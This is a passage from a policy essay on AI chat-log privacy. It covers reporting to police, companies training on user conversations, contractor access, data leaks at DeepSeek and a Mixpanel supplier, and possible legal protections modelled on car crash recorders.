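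Looser criteria will also send the police to more people who meant no harm, such as a novelist or a teenager venting after a fight. According to Edelson, OpenAI warned that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. A mistaken report is more serious than a mistaken ban because it could bring armed police to someone's door, rather than just closing their account.

Shorter retention periods would do little to limit this route, because a company reports an urgent threat within hours or days. A written legal threshold for reporting would help more. The EU has one for hosting services, which must tell the authorities if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but it isn't settled which chatbots count as hosting services. A provider could also record each decision to report or not report, with its reasons, so that an independent reviewer could look for both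 unwarranted reports and threats that should have been reported.

### Training on users' conversations

AI companies don't need a court or a police officer to find a new use for logs. Several have changed their own terms:

- **Anthropic** stopped excluding consumers' chats from training by default in 2025. It asked users to choose, with the switch set to allow training. The change applied to new chats and to old ones that users resumed.
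- **Google** began using a sample of the files people upload to Gemini to improve its services in September 2025, unless they turned the setting off.
- **Meta** began using people's conversations with its AI to personalise posts and adverts in many countries in December 2025.
- **GitHub**, which belongs to Microsoft, began training on data from individual users of its Copilot programming assistant in April 2026, unless they opted out.

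These companies announced the changes, unlike General Motors, which told drivers it wasn't selling their data. But a preset switch is weak consent, particularly from someone who wants to get past a pop-up and finish some work. Resuming an old chat can also add text written under the previous terms to the training data.

Business customers usually have better protection, because Anthropic and OpenAI don't train on their data by default.

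Anthropic's privacy policy allows it to use consumer conversations flagged for safety reasons to improve its detection of harmful content, enforce its rules or advance safety research, even if the user has opted out of model training. If the system mistakenly flags a novelist's question about poison, that question may still help to train a model.

Part of this exception is reasonable. A classifier that recognises poisoning plots has to learn from examples, and without the exception an attacker could withhold the best ones by changing a setting. Under the GDPR's compatibility test, training such a classifier is closely linked to the purpose of monitoring. "AI safety research" is much broader, since it could cover general work on a commercial model's behaviour.

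A legal limit on reuse would work best here. It could let a company use flagged text to detect the kind of harm that caused the flag, and require consent for any other use. Storing flagged text separately would make the rule easier to check, especially if the staff who train general models couldn't access it. Deleting a conversation after training is too late, because it doesn't remove what the model has learned from it.

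### Staff, contractors and leaks

Training often involves people reading chats. In August 2025, Business Insider reported that contractors who rated conversations with Meta's AI had regularly seen personal details, including names and phone numbers. Once human reviewers have seen a Gemini chat, Google keeps it for up to three years, separated from the user's account, even if the user deletes it. As with Tesla's camera clips, reviewers may have to see the content, but they can usually do the work without knowing whose it is.

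Access records can help catch an employee who opens chats out of curiosity, and may deter others. They do much less against an outsider who gets around the company's controls. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek secured the database after Wiz reported it. If DeepSeek had kept its logs for less time, less data would have been exposed.

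A leak at one of OpenAI's suppliers in November 2025 did less damage. An attacker copied data from Mixpanel, which analysed how customers used OpenAI's API website. The data included names, email addresses and rough locations, which could help a criminal write a convincing fake message. It contained no prompts, responses or passwords, because Mixpanel didn't hold them. Rough car positions had similarly limited the damage in the Volkswagen leak.

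### What a legal bar could stop

American law protects the few seconds of data in a car's crash recorder more specifically than it protects years of conversations with an AI. The recorder's data belong to the car's owner or lessee, but no federal law gives AI users similar ownership of a provider's logs. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts when some online services may disclose people's messages, but it is unsettled how far the Act covers chatbots. The Act also does little to stop a company from using the messages for its own purposes.

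Judge Jed Rakoff held that lawyer-client privilege did not protect a defendant's exchanges with Claude. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he ruled this way partly because Anthropic reserves the right in its privacy policy to disclose data to third parties, including government authorities, and to use it for training. A broad privacy policy can therefore weaken a user's position in court even if the company never exercises those rights.

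Copying the crash-recorder law could stop a provider from selling conversations, or from giving them to the police without a warrant, consent or an emergency. It wouldn't have stopped Wang's order, because a court can authorise access to crash data too. American law protects cockpit voice recordings more strongly. Parties to a lawsuit can't normally demand recordings that investigators haven't published, unless a judge decides that a fair trial requires them. A similar rule for safety logs would let companies investigate misuse without making the logs routinely available in later disputes.

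Such a rule could also hurt users. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, and their complaint relies heavily on his conversations with ChatGPT. If he had deleted them and OpenAI had erased its copies, the family might never have learned what the chatbot told him. A customer whose agent made an unauthorised payment may also need a log. Someone the provider wrongly reported may need the full conversation to show its innocent context.

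These people need the evidence, but the provider doesn't have to keep everyone's conversations for years to supply it. A provider could let users download a complete, signed record of a task before deleting its own copy. It could also pause deletion when a user complains, appeals a ban or brings a claim, but only for the records involved. These measures would not help a family that finds out a year later. Some people will lose evidence under any time limit, which the CNIL accepted for rental cars.
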